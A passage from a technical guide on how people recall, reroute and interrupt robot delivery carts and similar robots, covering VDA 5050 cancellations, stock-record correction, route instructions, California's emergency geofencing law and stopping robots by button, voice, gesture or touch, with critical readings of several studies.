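A late recall can do more harm if the cart has already started another errand, such as taking fuses to an electrician. If the cancellation includes the plumber's order number, it fails harmlessly because the cart is now on a different order. But the order number is optional in VDA 5050, and a cancellation without it ends whatever the cart is doing. The electrician then loses his delivery and the plumber's problem remains, so every recall should include the number of the order it is meant to cancel.

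Including the order number also deals with most double taps. Without it, the second tap cancels the return trip and leaves the cart idle in the corridor with the wrong box. Double taps can also create two replacement errands, for instance when the storekeeper and the plumber both notice the mistake. The software should link each replacement to the original order and refuse to create a second one for that order.

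### Correcting the stock record

VDA's standard doesn't cover links to external IT systems, so a cart can complete a recall correctly while the stock record stays wrong. Suppose the stores hold 12 boxes of 22-millimetre elbows and 20 boxes of 15-millimetre ones, and the storekeeper loads a 15-millimetre box for a 22-millimetre order. The record will show 11 boxes of 22-millimetre elbows and 20 of 15-millimetre, but the shelves will hold 12 and 19.

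| Moment | Record (22 mm / 15 mm) | Shelves (22 mm / 15 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 12 / 20 | 12 / 20 |
| The wrong box leaves | 11 / 20 | 12 / 19 |
| The wrong box is back on its own shelf | 11 / 20 | 12 / 20 |
| The storekeeper reverses the booking | 12 / 20 | 12 / 20 |
| The right box leaves | 11 / 20 | 11 / 20 |

If nobody reverses the booking, the record will show 10 boxes of 22-millimetre elbows when the shelf has 11. One such error is trivial, but enough of them will make the system reorder elbows that the stores already have.

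Correcting the record automatically can make things worse. If the software records the returned box as 22-millimetre elbows because those were ordered, somebody may put it on the 22-millimetre shelf. The next person to collect from that shelf could send out the same wrong box. Someone should scan or read the label on the returned box before the record changes.

The right correction also depends on the cause. If the plumber ordered 15-millimetre elbows by mistake, the record was accurate when the box left, and the storekeeper only has to book the box back in. Reissuing the original order would send the plumber the same box again.

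### A button that means "something failed"

Recalling a robot could take people less effort if software worked out what had gone wrong. Terashima, Yano and colleagues tested this at the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan and reported the results in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026). Their robot, which had wheels and an arm, took orders and served items in a mock restaurant. It used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to choose one action at a time from a list of skills such as moving and grasping.

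Customers had a tablet with a single button. Pressing it at any stage signaled only that something had failed. The software then gave the language model the customer's order and the list of actions so far, and the model inferred the mistake and made a new plan. If somebody pressed the button while the robot was holding the wrong drink, for example, the model could infer that the drink was wrong and send the robot for the right one.

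The researchers ran the experiment once without the button and once with it, using the same room layout and objects but different participants. People took part in groups, so there were more participants than tasks.

| | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 | 133 |
| Tasks | 38 | 50 |
| Tasks completed | 21 (55%) | 43 (86%) |
| Completed after a press | none | 8 |
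| Completed without a press | 21 (55%) | 35 (70%) |
| Questionnaires returned | 36 | 36 |
| Found the robot's behaviour unexpected, out of 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Felt anxious at times, out of 5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Most failures in the first experiment happened because the robot misheard the order or mistook one object for another. It could not detect these mistakes, so it could not have asked for help. People in that experiment rated their desire to give further instructions or point out failures at 4.5 out of 5.

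#### How much the button helped

The increase from 55% to 86% overstates the button's effect. In the second experiment, the robot completed 35 of 50 tasks (70%) without anyone pressing the button, 15 percentage points more than in the first. The button added the other 16 points.

The 15-point gap could be due to chance. In experiments of this size, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the robot and the customers did equally well both times. The second group may also have spoken more clearly or ordered easier items. A better test would randomly assign each group of customers a tablet with or without the button.

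The button might have helped more in the first experiment, where more tasks went wrong. Customers in the second experiment rescued 8 of the 15 tasks that needed it. At the same rate, customers in the first would have rescued about 9 of their 17 failed tasks, raising the success rate from 55% to 79%. A fair estimate of the benefit is therefore 16 to 24 percentage points.

#### Missed failures and anxiety

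Customers pressed the button eight times and the robot recovered the task each time, so the language model apparently produced a workable correction in every case. But eight is a small sample, and a true success rate of 70% would still produce eight successes in a row about one time in 17. The seven remaining failures happened because nobody pressed the button.

Terashima and colleagues report that some people did not notice the mistake. Others, especially primary school children, tended not to press even when the robot failed. The children also found the robot's next action harder to predict than adults did. A newer language model would not solve this. The participants were watching the robot closely at an event, and the researchers expect people to catch fewer failures in ordinary use. A plumber busy at the far end of the building will not see the cart's mistake until the cart arrives.

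The researchers suggest that the button reduced anxiety just by being there, since more than 90% of users never pressed it. This is plausible, but the robot also made fewer mistakes in the second experiment, which could have reassured people just as well. Only 36 people in each experiment returned a questionnaire, and 16 of them were students in the second experiment, compared with 10 in the first. Comparing only the customers whose orders went smoothly would show more clearly whether an unused button calms people.

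### One button or a menu of reasons

A single button is quick and works for someone who can see that something is wrong but not what. However, it gives the software little information. If the robot has mistaken 15-millimetre elbows for 22-millimetre ones, its list of actions shows a perfect delivery, and the model has to guess whether the item, the room or the order was wrong. In a restaurant, a wrong guess means another trip to the kitchen. In the stores, it can also put a false entry in the stock record.

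A menu collects that information directly, at the price of a few seconds and some reading. The reason someone taps can then determine the rest of the recall:

| Reason | The box | The stock record | The next errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item loaded | Back to its own shelf | Reverse the original booking | The same order again |
| Wrong item ordered | Back to its own shelf | Book the box back in | A corrected order |
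| Damaged | To a shelf for inspection | Book it as unusable | The same order again |
| No longer needed | Back to its own shelf | Book the box back in | None |
| Don't know | To the storekeeper | No change until someone has checked | None until someone has checked |

A cart can combine the single button with the list of five reasons. One press pauses the cart, and the screen then shows the list. The "don't know" option keeps the main advantage of the single button. A language model could put the most likely reason at the top, as long as a person confirms it before the stock record changes. A spoken correction such as "not that one" could give the same information, but the robot might mishear it just as it misheard the order.

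The button also needs a label that describes what it does. An illustration in the Kyushu paper shows a customer pressing a button marked "stop", but pressing it makes the robot replan and start moving again. Someone who presses it to make the robot stand still could be hurt when the robot moves.

### Scanning at loading

Checking the item before the robot leaves can prevent a recall. If the storekeeper scans the box as it goes onto the cart, the software can compare it with the order and keep the cart at the stores until the box and order match.

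Existing interfaces can support a check that the robot has the right item. In VDA 5050, a pick-up instruction can include the identity of the load, and the cart can report what it has picked up, for instance from a barcode or radio tag. Fleet control can then hold back the rest of the route until the two match. The cart can also report the load's weight, which may reveal a half-empty box. Delivery requests in OSRF's *Supporting a new Task in RMF* include the product and quantity, which software can check against a scan.

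Whether scanning is worth the effort depends on how often people load the wrong item. It saves time overall if

p × c × C > s

where p is the share of deliveries with the wrong item, c the share of those that a scan catches, C the time that each mistake costs and s the time for one scan. Suppose a scan takes 3 seconds and catches three-quarters of the mistakes, and each mistake costs the storekeeper and the plumber 10 minutes between them. Scanning then pays off if more than about one delivery in 150 is wrong. These numbers are illustrative, and a site can replace them with its own after logging its recalls for a month.

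The scan misses some mistakes. A box can have the right label and the wrong contents, and a hurried storekeeper may scan the label on the shelf instead of the one on the box. The scan also doesn't help if the plumber ordered the wrong elbows, because the box then matches the order. To help prevent that, the ordering screen could show a picture and the size before he confirms. A restaurant robot can similarly read the order back to the customer, which would have given the Kyushu robot's customers a chance to correct a misheard order before the robot set off.

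## Giving a robot a route it cannot find itself

The cart stuck behind the pallets has the right box and destination, but its map does not show the new ramp around the corner. Someone who has walked over the ramp could give the cart the route in about a minute, if the cart can accept route instructions.

### Why a robot misses a usable route

A planner searches a map of the building for a route. The map usually stores the floor as a grid of small squares, each free or occupied, or as a network of points joined by links. Each square or link has a number, such as the time needed to cross it, and the planner looks for the path with the lowest total. If the map has no free squares or link for a passage, the planner cannot use that passage, even if it is open in the building and would be shorter.

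The cart can update its map only where its sensors reach. Even a cart standing in front of a passage may be unable to tell whether it can go through:

| Passage | What the sensors detect | What a person may know |
|---|---|---|
| Closed door | A flat surface, like a wall | A porter will open it at ten o'clock |
| New ramp | A sloping surface | It can bear 300 kilograms |
| Empty corridor | Free floor | A crew has reserved it for a delivery of glass |
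| Fresh concrete | Level floor | It will not bear a wheel until tomorrow |

A ramp can look like an obstacle. Suppose the cart's scanner sweeps a level plane 20 centimetres above the floor, and the ramp rises 5 centimetres per metre. The beam hits the ramp 4 metres past its foot, and the reflection looks like a wall. This apparent wall would disappear once the cart was on the ramp and tilted with it, but the cart never gets that far if its planner has ruled out the ramp.

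Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, describe similar trouble in Seoul, where they observed delivery robots in two districts for more than 120 hours. Some robots stalled at pavement ramps. The robots could steer round dogs, signs and boxes, but a shopkeeper said that when a parked bike blocked the way, the robot sometimes waited until someone moved it.

### A carpentry rover on a building site

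Wu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-Centered Construction Robotics*, took a wheeled rover from Carnegie Mellon University to an active building site. They had watched carpenters there assemble formwork, the panels that mould concrete walls, and counted more than 20 trips to fetch tools and materials in one hour. The rover could carry up to 35 kilograms, and the carpenters controlled it with a keypad they could use in work gloves.

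Three workers tried it in an area of 45 by 35 metres. They sent the rover to a workbench about 15 metres away, called it back once it was loaded, and had it accompany them along the wall. They did each task twice, and the rover completed all of them, although it sometimes paused at gaps barely wider than itself. In a group interview afterwards, the workers said the rover was safe and comfortable to work beside.

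Before the trials, the researchers steered the rover around the area with a joystick for one or two loops. They built a three-dimensional model of the site from the rover's laser scans, then flattened the model into a grid so that ladders and protruding beams appeared on the map. Sending and summoning the rover could be so simple because its routes had already been established.

The researchers then added a run through a part of the site that they had mapped only sparsely. The run ended early. The map lacked detail, and the rover failed to detect some protruding pipes and misjudged its own position. The rover had a laser scanner on top, a second one low at the front to detect objects as short as 8 centimetres, and two cameras.

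This failed run is more useful for understanding route instructions than the six successful ones. A robot finds its position largely by matching what its scanners detect to the map, and a sparse map gives it little to match. If a worker marks a ramp correctly but the cart's estimate of its position is half a metre out, the cart will drive half a metre to one side of the ramp. So a worker who opens a passage through an unmapped area should also check that the cart can work out its position there. Driving it through once under supervision lets it record the walls and columns it passes.

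The rover's software also separated choosing a path from avoiding a collision. A conventional program first discarded every movement that would exceed the rover's physical limits or risk hitting something. A learned network then chose among the remaining movements, favouring those that would disturb the workers least.

Wu and colleagues tested this arrangement in a laboratory, with two team members acting as workers. Adding the version of the network they had trained on carpenters' habits cut the rover's freeze rate from 0.95 to 0.10 and raised the share of successful deliveries from 83% to 100%. The collision rate, which included minor bumps, stayed at 5%. A good route instruction would probably also reduce freezing without reducing collisions, so the cart still needs its separate safety scanner.

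### Attendants who correct routes by hand

Cheon and Shin found that attendants in casual clothes followed the robots in Seoul, although the robots seemed to travel alone. The attendants used phones and controllers to adjust routes, change speeds and deal with faults. In the mornings, they drove the robots by hand to the places where the robots waited for orders. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy".

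An attendant's correction helps the next robot only if the software stores it, so a drain that attendants steer robots around every day should go on the map.

Other people on the street learn a lot about the robots' routes. A cargo driver told Cheon and Shin that two robots came past together at lunchtime, so he moved his cart aside. A security guard had concluded that the robots had trouble at corners because they could not see sideways. Such people could report a blocked pavement long before an attendant arrived, but they may not expect a robot to accept the information.

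In *More than just a Tool*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) found such doubts in a small virtual-reality study. Twelve employees of the Honda Research Institute walked on a treadmill through a simulated city, where they met pedestrians and delivery robots. In some scenes, one road user could warn another that a road was closed. Eleven participants said they found it hard to communicate with the robots. One thought there was no point in telling a robot about a blocked road because "it won't understand". Another might have helped if they had known the robot could respond to their voice.

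The participants were employees of one company, aged 26 to 35, reacting to simulated robots, so the study cannot show how often people on a real street would keep quiet. But a robot that accepts reports could easily make that obvious, for instance with a button labelled "Way blocked?". After someone presses it, the screen should show what has changed, such as "Corridor B closed until 15:00", so that the person has a reason to report the next problem.

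### Five ways to give a route instruction

Many planners use a search method called A* (pronounced "A star"). For each place the cart could go next, A* adds the cost of getting there to the estimated cost of continuing to the destination. It explores the place with the lowest total first and repeats this until it reaches the destination. A person can influence the route by adding a link, changing a cost or supplying a recorded path.

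| Method | What the person does | What changes in the planner | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a map | Taps the foot and the top of the ramp on a screen | A new link, with a length and a speed | A misplaced point takes the path over the ramp's edge |
| Zones | Draws a shape and opens or closes it | The squares inside become available or unavailable | The shape covers more floor than the person meant |
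| Leading the cart once | Walks the route with the cart following | A recorded path, with scans of the surroundings | The recording includes a detour round a bucket that is gone an hour later |
| Takeover | Steers the cart up the ramp | Nothing, unless the software saves the trip | The next cart gets stuck in the same place |
| Spoken directions | Says "take the ramp behind the lift" | A link or a cost, once software has matched the words to the map | The software picks the wrong lift |

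Leading the cart is usually the best choice for the new ramp. It takes longer than tapping two points, but it gives the cart scans it can use to work out its position and shows whether the cart fits through. Zones are better for closures, because a worker can close a wet floor without going near it.

Software can match a spoken phrase such as "the corridor by the lift" to a corridor on the map, but it can't match a ramp that isn't on the map. Even if the software recognises every word, speech therefore works better for telling the cart that a mapped passage is closed than for adding a missing one. However the instruction is given, the cart should show the new path on its screen and wait for someone to confirm it.

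#### Typed reasons in a simulation

*Interoceptive Robotic Agents for Shared Control and Learning in Collaborative Construction Work*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhou, Menassa and Kamat, proposes software that asks supervisors to type in a reason when their correction differs greatly from the robot's own decision. The software extracts information about the terrain and the order of tasks from the answer and attaches it to places on the map. A note about uneven ground, for example, can make the robot slow down there in future. The software can also learn a speed profile from one trip corrected by a person, which would suit a ramp that needs care at the top.

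In one of their simulations, two small robots shared a path to a workspace, and the second had to wait until the first had delivered its material and reversed out. A door on a building site needs the same kind of condition, because the link exists only while the door is open. But the researchers programmed the waiting rule directly, so the simulation does not show that software can reliably extract such a rule from a typed sentence.

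Zhou and colleagues change the planner's behaviour by adding a penalty for rough ground to A*'s estimate of the remaining cost. A* is certain to find the lowest-cost path only if this estimate never exceeds the real remaining cost, and the penalty can make it do so. Adding the penalty to the cost of crossing the rough ground instead avoids the problem.

#### Preferences and closures

Zhou and colleagues also combine a person's input with the robot's decision instead of letting the person override it. This makes sense when the input is unreliable, like the noisy commands from a brainwave reader that they used in their tests. It can also work when the person is expressing a preference, such as keeping to the quieter of two corridors.

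Closing a corridor should remove it from the planner's options altogether, even if that leaves the cart with no route and it has to wait. If the software instead adds 100 seconds to the estimated travel time through a corridor with wet concrete, and the only other route takes 120 seconds longer, the planner will still send the cart through the concrete.

#### What a route instruction must leave alone

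A route instruction adds a path to the planner's options, but obstacle detection, the boundary of the approved area, and the manufacturer's limits on speed, slope and load still apply. A worker may set a lower speed for a ramp but not one above the manufacturer's limit, and adding a ramp to the map does not make it safe if it is too steep for the robot.

If the planner treats the reflection from the ramp as a wall, the installer can mark the slope on the planner's map and leave the scanner's stop zone as it is. This is safer than turning off the scanner near the ramp. With a stop zone 2 metres long, a reflection 4 metres beyond the foot of the ramp does not trigger a stop. On a ramp twice as steep, the reflection is only 2 metres beyond the foot, and the cart may stop before it starts to climb. In that case, the cart should not use the ramp unless the manufacturer provides a tested setting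 for it.

### Whether the ramp saves time

Suppose the cart can reach the plumber by a known route of 180 metres or over the unmapped ramp, which is 40 metres. On its first trip over the ramp, the cart drives at 0.3 metres per second.

| Route | Length | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known route | 180 m | 1.2 m/s | 150 seconds |
| Ramp, first trip | 40 m | 0.3 m/s | 133 seconds |
| Ramp, later trips | 40 m | 1.2 m/s | 33 seconds |

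The first trip saves 17 seconds, less than the minute somebody spent giving the instruction. Each later trip saves 117 seconds, so over ten trips the cart saves about 18 minutes.

The slow first trip is worthwhile because it gives a person time to intervene. With the reaction time and braking rate assumed earlier, and a slope of 5 centimetres per metre, a cart driving down the ramp at 0.3 metres per second needs about 0.4 metres to stop after somebody notices a problem. At full speed, it needs about 2 metres.

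At a cautious first-trip speed of 0.25 metres per second, the ramp would take 160 seconds, 10 more than the known route. A planner that compares only times would never choose the ramp, so the cart would never make the slow trip that allows it to go faster. The worker should be able to order the first trip directly, or the planner should compare routes using the later speed.

The ramp may also be impassable. If the cart gets halfway, has to back down at the same speed and then takes the known route, the delivery takes 283 seconds, 133 more than if it had taken the known route from the start. For a single delivery, trying the ramp saves time on average only if the chance of failure is below about one in nine. If the cart will make ten deliveries, trying it saves time on average even with an 85% chance of failure.

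That result is a good reason not to let the planner decide on time alone. The planner counts a failed attempt as a delay, but a ramp that collapses can injure someone. A person has to check that the ramp can bear the cart, no matter how much time it would save. One successful trip with an empty cart doesn't prove the ramp can bear a heavy load, so someone should also watch the first heavily loaded trip before the speed limit goes up.

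### Author, scope and expiry

The ramp's entry on the map should include who added it, what it applies to and when it ends. For example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Passage | From corridor B to the east stairwell, over the new ramp |
| Author | The site carpenter, who checked the ramp at 08:10 |
| Scope | Carts of up to 300 kilograms including their load; both directions; 0.3 m/s until somebody has approved a higher speed |
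| Expiry | 17:00 today |
| Reason | Pallets in corridor A |

If the map doesn't record who added a passage, nobody knows whom to ask about it. Suppose a cart's wheels slip on the ramp at noon. The supervisor finds the passage on the map but cannot tell whether the carpenter or a visitor added it. He can leave it open and hope that someone checked it, or close it and lose almost two minutes on every trip. The software also needs the person's identity to enforce the rule that only somebody who has checked a floor may open it, so a shared login such as "tablet 3" is not enough.

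An instruction that doesn't specify which carts it applies to can send the wrong cart into danger. Carts in a fleet often share a map, so if the entry for a ramp gives no weight limit, a pallet carrier weighing 900 kilograms may take a ramp built for 300. The opposite mistake is to store the ramp on only one cart. If a central fleet control system chooses the routes, it will keep sending every cart the long way round.

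If the passage has no expiry, it stays on the map after the builders have taken the ramp away. A cart on the night shift then drives towards a drop that its scanner cannot detect, because the beam passes above the edge. The harm from a forgotten closure is less obvious. If the ramp stays closed for no reason, a cart that would have used it 30 times a day loses about an hour of driving every day.

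The planner also has to handle a cart that is still on the ramp when the entry expires. If the link expires at 17:00, the planner may have no path left and stop the cart on the ramp. The crossing takes 133 seconds at 0.3 metres per second, so the cart should not start after 16:57.

It is usually safe for a temporary opening to expire, because the passage is then closed, but when a closure expires, carts can return whether or not the danger has passed. A timer works for drying concrete if the crew sets a generous time. For an open pit or a damaged floor, the closure should stay in place until a person has checked the hazard and lifted the closure. The site can remind whoever closed the passage, so that it does not stay closed for weeks.

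### California's emergency messages

San Francisco's fire department repeatedly complained about driverless cars entering emergency zones, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Since 1 July 2026, California law has let police officers, firefighters, dispatchers and other emergency officials tell a manufacturer to keep its cars out of an area, or get them to leave it, by sending an "emergency geofencing message".

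Under the law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), an official can give the location in a message as an address, an intersection or coordinates, or in any other customary way. The message must include an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and an official can extend that duration.

A further law, Senate Bill 1246, adds requirements from July 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Together, the two laws set these deadlines:

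| What the manufacturer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Give an official who wants to use the system the necessary information | 30 business days |
| Answer an emergency official's call | 30 seconds |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes after receiving the message |
| Acknowledge the message | 2 minutes, from July 2028 |

The two-minute limit applies only to sending the direction, and the 2024 law sets no deadline for the last car to leave the area. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could drive into the area from well outside before the manufacturer had to send the direction. Legal 500 reports that from July 2028, local authorities will be able to seek penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes.

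#### A timer or a release

The April 2025 draft rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2025) banned driverless cars from the area until the agency that had sent the message allowed them back. The final version instead bans them for the stated duration and any extension.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that commenters thought the draft went beyond state law, and the department agreed. That legal reason does not show that a timer is safer. With a timer, if a fire lasts longer than expected and nobody remembers to extend the message, cars may return while firefighters are still in the road. Under the draft, a forgotten message could have kept cars out of a street indefinitely.

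#### Advice and driving

California's rules also distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a remote assistant may give a driverless car information or advice so that it can continue its trip, and may revise its goals, while a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

The same distinction applies to carts. A person can give a cart a route to follow or take over driving it, and taking over requires a live view and a fast connection if the person is not beside the cart. A supplier that offers "remote assistance" should say which of the two it means.

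#### Closing an area on a building site

A site can set separate deadlines for sending a closure, getting an acknowledgement from every cart and clearing the area. If only 11 of 12 carts acknowledge a closure, the supervisor should send someone to stop the twelfth, because it may still drive into the area.

Carts already inside a closed area need a separate rule. If the software marks the whole area as impassable, the planner may find no permitted path out and leave the cart in the way. The software should therefore let these carts leave by a route that a person has chosen, or tell them to stand still if moving would be more dangerous. For example, when someone has collapsed in a corridor, a cart at the far end can drive away, but one beside the rescuers should stay put until they wave it off or push it aside.

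## Interrupting by voice, gesture or touch, and what the robot learns

If the cart on the building floor is heading for a ladder and the plumber is too far away to reach the cart's button, he will probably shout. Someone closer may hold up a hand or push the cart. People already use these signals with each other and need no training to give them. But a robot has to interpret a shout before it can obey, and it can do so wrongly or too late.

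### What people mean by "stop"

The word "stop" can tell a robot to stand still, to wait and then carry on, to give up what it is doing, or never to do it again. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) examines how people used the word with a small wheeled robot that searched an unfamiliar building. The operators gave spoken instructions from elsewhere, using a live map and photographs. One experimenter interpreted their words and another steered the robot with a joystick, though the operators believed it was autonomous.

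The researchers sorted 132 uses of "stop" by timing and looked for signs that the operator was correcting an instruction. Their counts are rough because they had to infer this from the rest of the conversation.

| When the operator said "stop" | Uses | Part of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 38 | 0 |
| While the operator and robot were clarifying the instruction | 9 | 7 |
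| While the robot was carrying it out | 71 | 12 |
| After the robot had finished | 14 | 0 |

In an original instruction, "stop" marked where the robot should halt or separated one step from the next. When operators said "stop" while the robot was moving, they mostly wanted it to halt so they could do something new, for example because a red bucket had appeared in a photograph. In 12 cases they then corrected the instruction by changing a detail or starting over.

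The researchers therefore recommend that a robot interrupted by "stop" compare the next instruction with the one it was carrying out. If an operator says "go straight five feet", then "stop", then "go east", the robot may have to combine the new direction with the old distance. They also suggest that a robot can probably ignore a "stop" that arrives just as it finishes.

That last suggestion is risky for a cart, which may already have started its next errand. A moving cart that hears "stop" should halt first and work out the meaning afterwards, since a needless halt wastes only a few seconds. The study also shows little about what people shout in an emergency, because its operators were in no danger and the robot was slow.

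### How people correct a robot unprompted

In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), 42 people directed a "trainee robot", played by a professional actor in mirrored sunglasses, as it put clothes into four baskets. For 26 participants, the actor deliberately made mistakes with six of the twelve items, most often by dropping them in the wrong basket.

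Participants responded to the robot's mistakes by repeating their instructions more loudly and in more detail, explaining the mistake, or doing the job themselves. Some laughed, and others did not react. Reactions weakened as the mistakes continued. Some people apologised or doubted their own instructions, so designers cannot count on users to report a fault as the robot's.

One participant prevented a mistake by saying "No, not that one" when the actor was about to drop an item in the wrong basket. This is the most useful kind of correction, but software that listens only for "stop" would miss it. Another participant asked for the nearest basket and added "not the one far from you". If the software recognized "far from you" but missed "not", it would choose the wrong basket.

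The participants could see that they were talking to a person, which probably made them more polite and more talkative than they would be with a cart. Still, the study gives designers a list of phrases and reactions to test.

### Detecting a mistake from someone's face

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that uses people's reactions to detect its errors. Software analyses facial movements and speech for signs of surprise. If it detects surprise while the robot is moving, or within three seconds of a movement, the robot pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says "no", the robot starts its recovery, and if they say "yes", the software becomes less sensitive for a while.

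In a study of 28 participants, half used a robot that watched for their reactions to its mistakes, and half used one that waited for them to report mistakes. The robot that watched for reactions detected mistakes sooner, after an average of 9.0 seconds rather than 11.2 in an assembly task and 4.8 rather than 6.7 in a packing task. It detected every mistake participants noticed, and picked up 38.5% of those in assembly and 53.8% of those in packing from a reaction. Participants were also more satisfied with how it handled errors, and one was relieved not to have to tell the robot it was wrong.

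People also reported mistakes sooner when the robot watched for reactions, and the researchers think its questions encouraged them. A simpler possible explanation is that the robot asked before people could make the slowest reports. Without those reports, the average reporting time would fall even if nobody spoke up sooner.

A cart covers almost 11 metres in nine seconds, so this method could help when a cart has the wrong box but not when it is heading for a ladder. The method also needs a view of the person's face, which a cart loses as it drives away. Each participant used the system in only one session, and the weakening reactions in the laundry study suggest that the system might detect less after a few weeks.

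### Speaking and drawing: the MIT forklift

As early as 2010, a forklift from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined spoken commands with commands drawn on a tablet. *Multimodal Interaction with an Autonomous Forklift*, by Correa, Walter and colleagues, describes the 2,700-kilogram machine, which was meant for outdoor military warehouses. A supervisor held the tablet, which showed the view from the forklift's cameras. Saying "Come to receiving" summoned the forklift. Circling a pallet on the picture told it to pick that pallet up, and circling a spot on the ground told it to put the pallet there.

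The supervisor could identify a pallet by drawing on the picture instead of describing it, which made speech recognition easier. The software also used the scene to interpret the drawing, so a rough circle around a pallet was enough. The tablet recorded speech only while the supervisor held down a button, which kept it from acting on other people's conversations.

Twelve engineering students tried the tablet after a five-minute introduction. Ten could tell when a pick-up had failed, although the only clue was that the task had disappeared from the list. Several asked for an explicit message. The test was meant to find problems for a later study and did not measure how well people could interrupt the forklift.

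The designers let anyone nearby stop the forklift by shouting "Forklift, stop moving!", which four microphones picked up, but only the person with the tablet could change its tasks. The same division suits voice commands on a cart. The software may not identify who is shouting, but that matters little if a shout can only stop the cart.

### A raised hand or a push

A worker can signal a robot cart with a raised hand when noise would drown out a shout, but only if a camera has a clear view of the hand. Reaching for a shelf looks much the same. The cart can pause for either movement, but a beckoning hand is an order to move, so the cart should ask for confirmation on its screen first.

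A robot arm can detect a push by comparing the force its motors exert with the force its planned movement should need. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the arm stops. Below that limit, some arms yield and let a person guide them. Because a push has a direction, a worker can move a gripper a few centimetres to the left without describing the spot. But the arm cannot easily tell a deliberate push from a stumble, so it should not store the new position until someone confirms it.

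Pushing is a bad way to stop a loaded cart because the person has to stand in its path.

### Why a shout cannot replace the button

Speech recognition can fail because of a drill, an accent, a dust mask or a word the software does not expect. Correa and colleagues trained the forklift on recordings of 20 people amid motor noise and beeping. That is too few voices to represent everyone on a large building site, and they do not report how many shouts the forklift missed.

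Making the software more sensitive catches more shouts but causes more false stops, for instance when one worker tells another to stop hammering. A longer phrase such as "Forklift, stop moving!" reduces false stops, but a frightened visitor won't know it.

It is also hard to prove that voice recognition is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that software misses fewer than one shout in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 successes in a row, with a realistic mix of voices and noise. A broken microphone can go undetected because its signal resembles that of a quiet room, whereas a broken wire in an emergency stop button halts the cart.

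A shout takes longer to stop the robot than a button press, even when the software recognizes it. The table uses the cart's speed, reaction time and braking rate from the earlier calculation, with illustrative times for the speech steps.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The plumber notices the danger and reacts | 1.0 s | 1.20 m |
| He says "stop" | 0.4 s | 0.48 m |
| The software waits for silence to be sure he has finished | 0.5 s | 0.60 m |
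| It recognises the word | 0.3 s | 0.36 m |
| The planner issues a stop command | 0.2 s | 0.24 m |
| The command reaches the motors | 0.1 s | 0.12 m |
| The cart brakes | 0.8 s | 0.48 m |
| **Total** | **3.3 s** | **3.5 m** |

If the plumber had a button within reach, the cart would stop in 1.8 metres. Software that listens for a single word can skip the wait for silence, which reduces the total distance with a shout to 2.9 metres. But if the first shout fails and the plumber needs two seconds to notice and repeat it, the cart travels another 2.4 metres.

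A voice command is still useful as an additional pause. If the plumber needs two seconds to reach the button, the cart travels 4.2 metres in that time, and a shout would stop it sooner. A radio stop on his belt would be faster than either and would not depend on speech recognition.

### Interrupting a learned policy

A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. Many of these models produce movements in short batches, because computing each one separately would be too slow. A new instruction may therefore have to wait until the current batch finishes.

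Suppose each batch lasts one second and takes 0.3 seconds to compute, and the robot computes the next batch while finishing the current one. If a new instruction arrives just after that computation begins, the robot finishes the current batch and then carries out a whole batch based on the old instruction. The new instruction takes effect after 1.3 seconds, during which a cart would travel about 1.6 metres.

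The robot could discard the old batch of movements at once, but the new ones may not follow smoothly, and a jerk could spill what it is carrying. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) identifies when to replace an earlier batch as a basic problem for robots that act and compute at the same time.

Recent systems deal with interruptions in different ways:

- **Two levels.** Hi Robot has one model that interprets instructions and another that produces the movements. When a user makes a spoken or typed correction, the system runs the first model again immediately. According to *ExpressMM* (2026), Hi Robot followed instructions more accurately and made more progress on its tasks than a single-level model did.
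- **Two models that allow the robot to listen while it acts.** *VITA-E* (2025) reports 30 trials of each kind of interruption. The robot obeyed a spoken "emergency stop" every time and switched to a new task in 93.3% of trials, or 28 out of 30. In the two failures, it answered the person but continued its old task.
- **Labels for each step.** *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household robot whose steps are each marked as interruptible at once, at the next safe point, or only at the end. In tests on a real robot, it always switched at the correct moment, while the systems it was compared with did so in at most 51.6% of cases on average.

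Thirty successes in a row are encouraging for a pause command but weak evidence that an emergency stop is reliable. A system that fails almost 10% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 30 trials in a row. A success rate also does not show how quickly the robot stopped.

CIRRA's perfect score shows only that the software follows its labels, and the labels could still be wrong. If someone marks a 20-second step as uninterruptible, a recall may have to wait up to 20 seconds. That delay may be sensible while the robot lowers a full glass, but no label should be able to delay the emergency stop.

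The two failures in VITA-E matter in practice because a person who hears the robot reply will assume it has understood. The robot should name the new task in its reply only after the software has switched to it. Otherwise, the person may walk away while the old task continues.

### Taking over and handing back

Sometimes steering a robot is quicker than explaining what it should do. A person could take over the MIT forklift by climbing into the cab and moving any of the controls. Correa and colleagues designed it never to compete with a human driver for control.

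The person taking over needs time to see where the robot is, what it was about to do and how the controls respond. If this takes five seconds and the cart keeps driving, it travels 6 metres with nobody fully in charge. The cart should therefore stop before the handover, so that a slow handover only causes a delay.

Remote steering adds video delay. The forklift's tablet refreshed its pictures twice a second, which was enough for choosing a pallet. A cart at full speed would move 0.6 metres between pictures, so a person steering by them would have to drive much more slowly.

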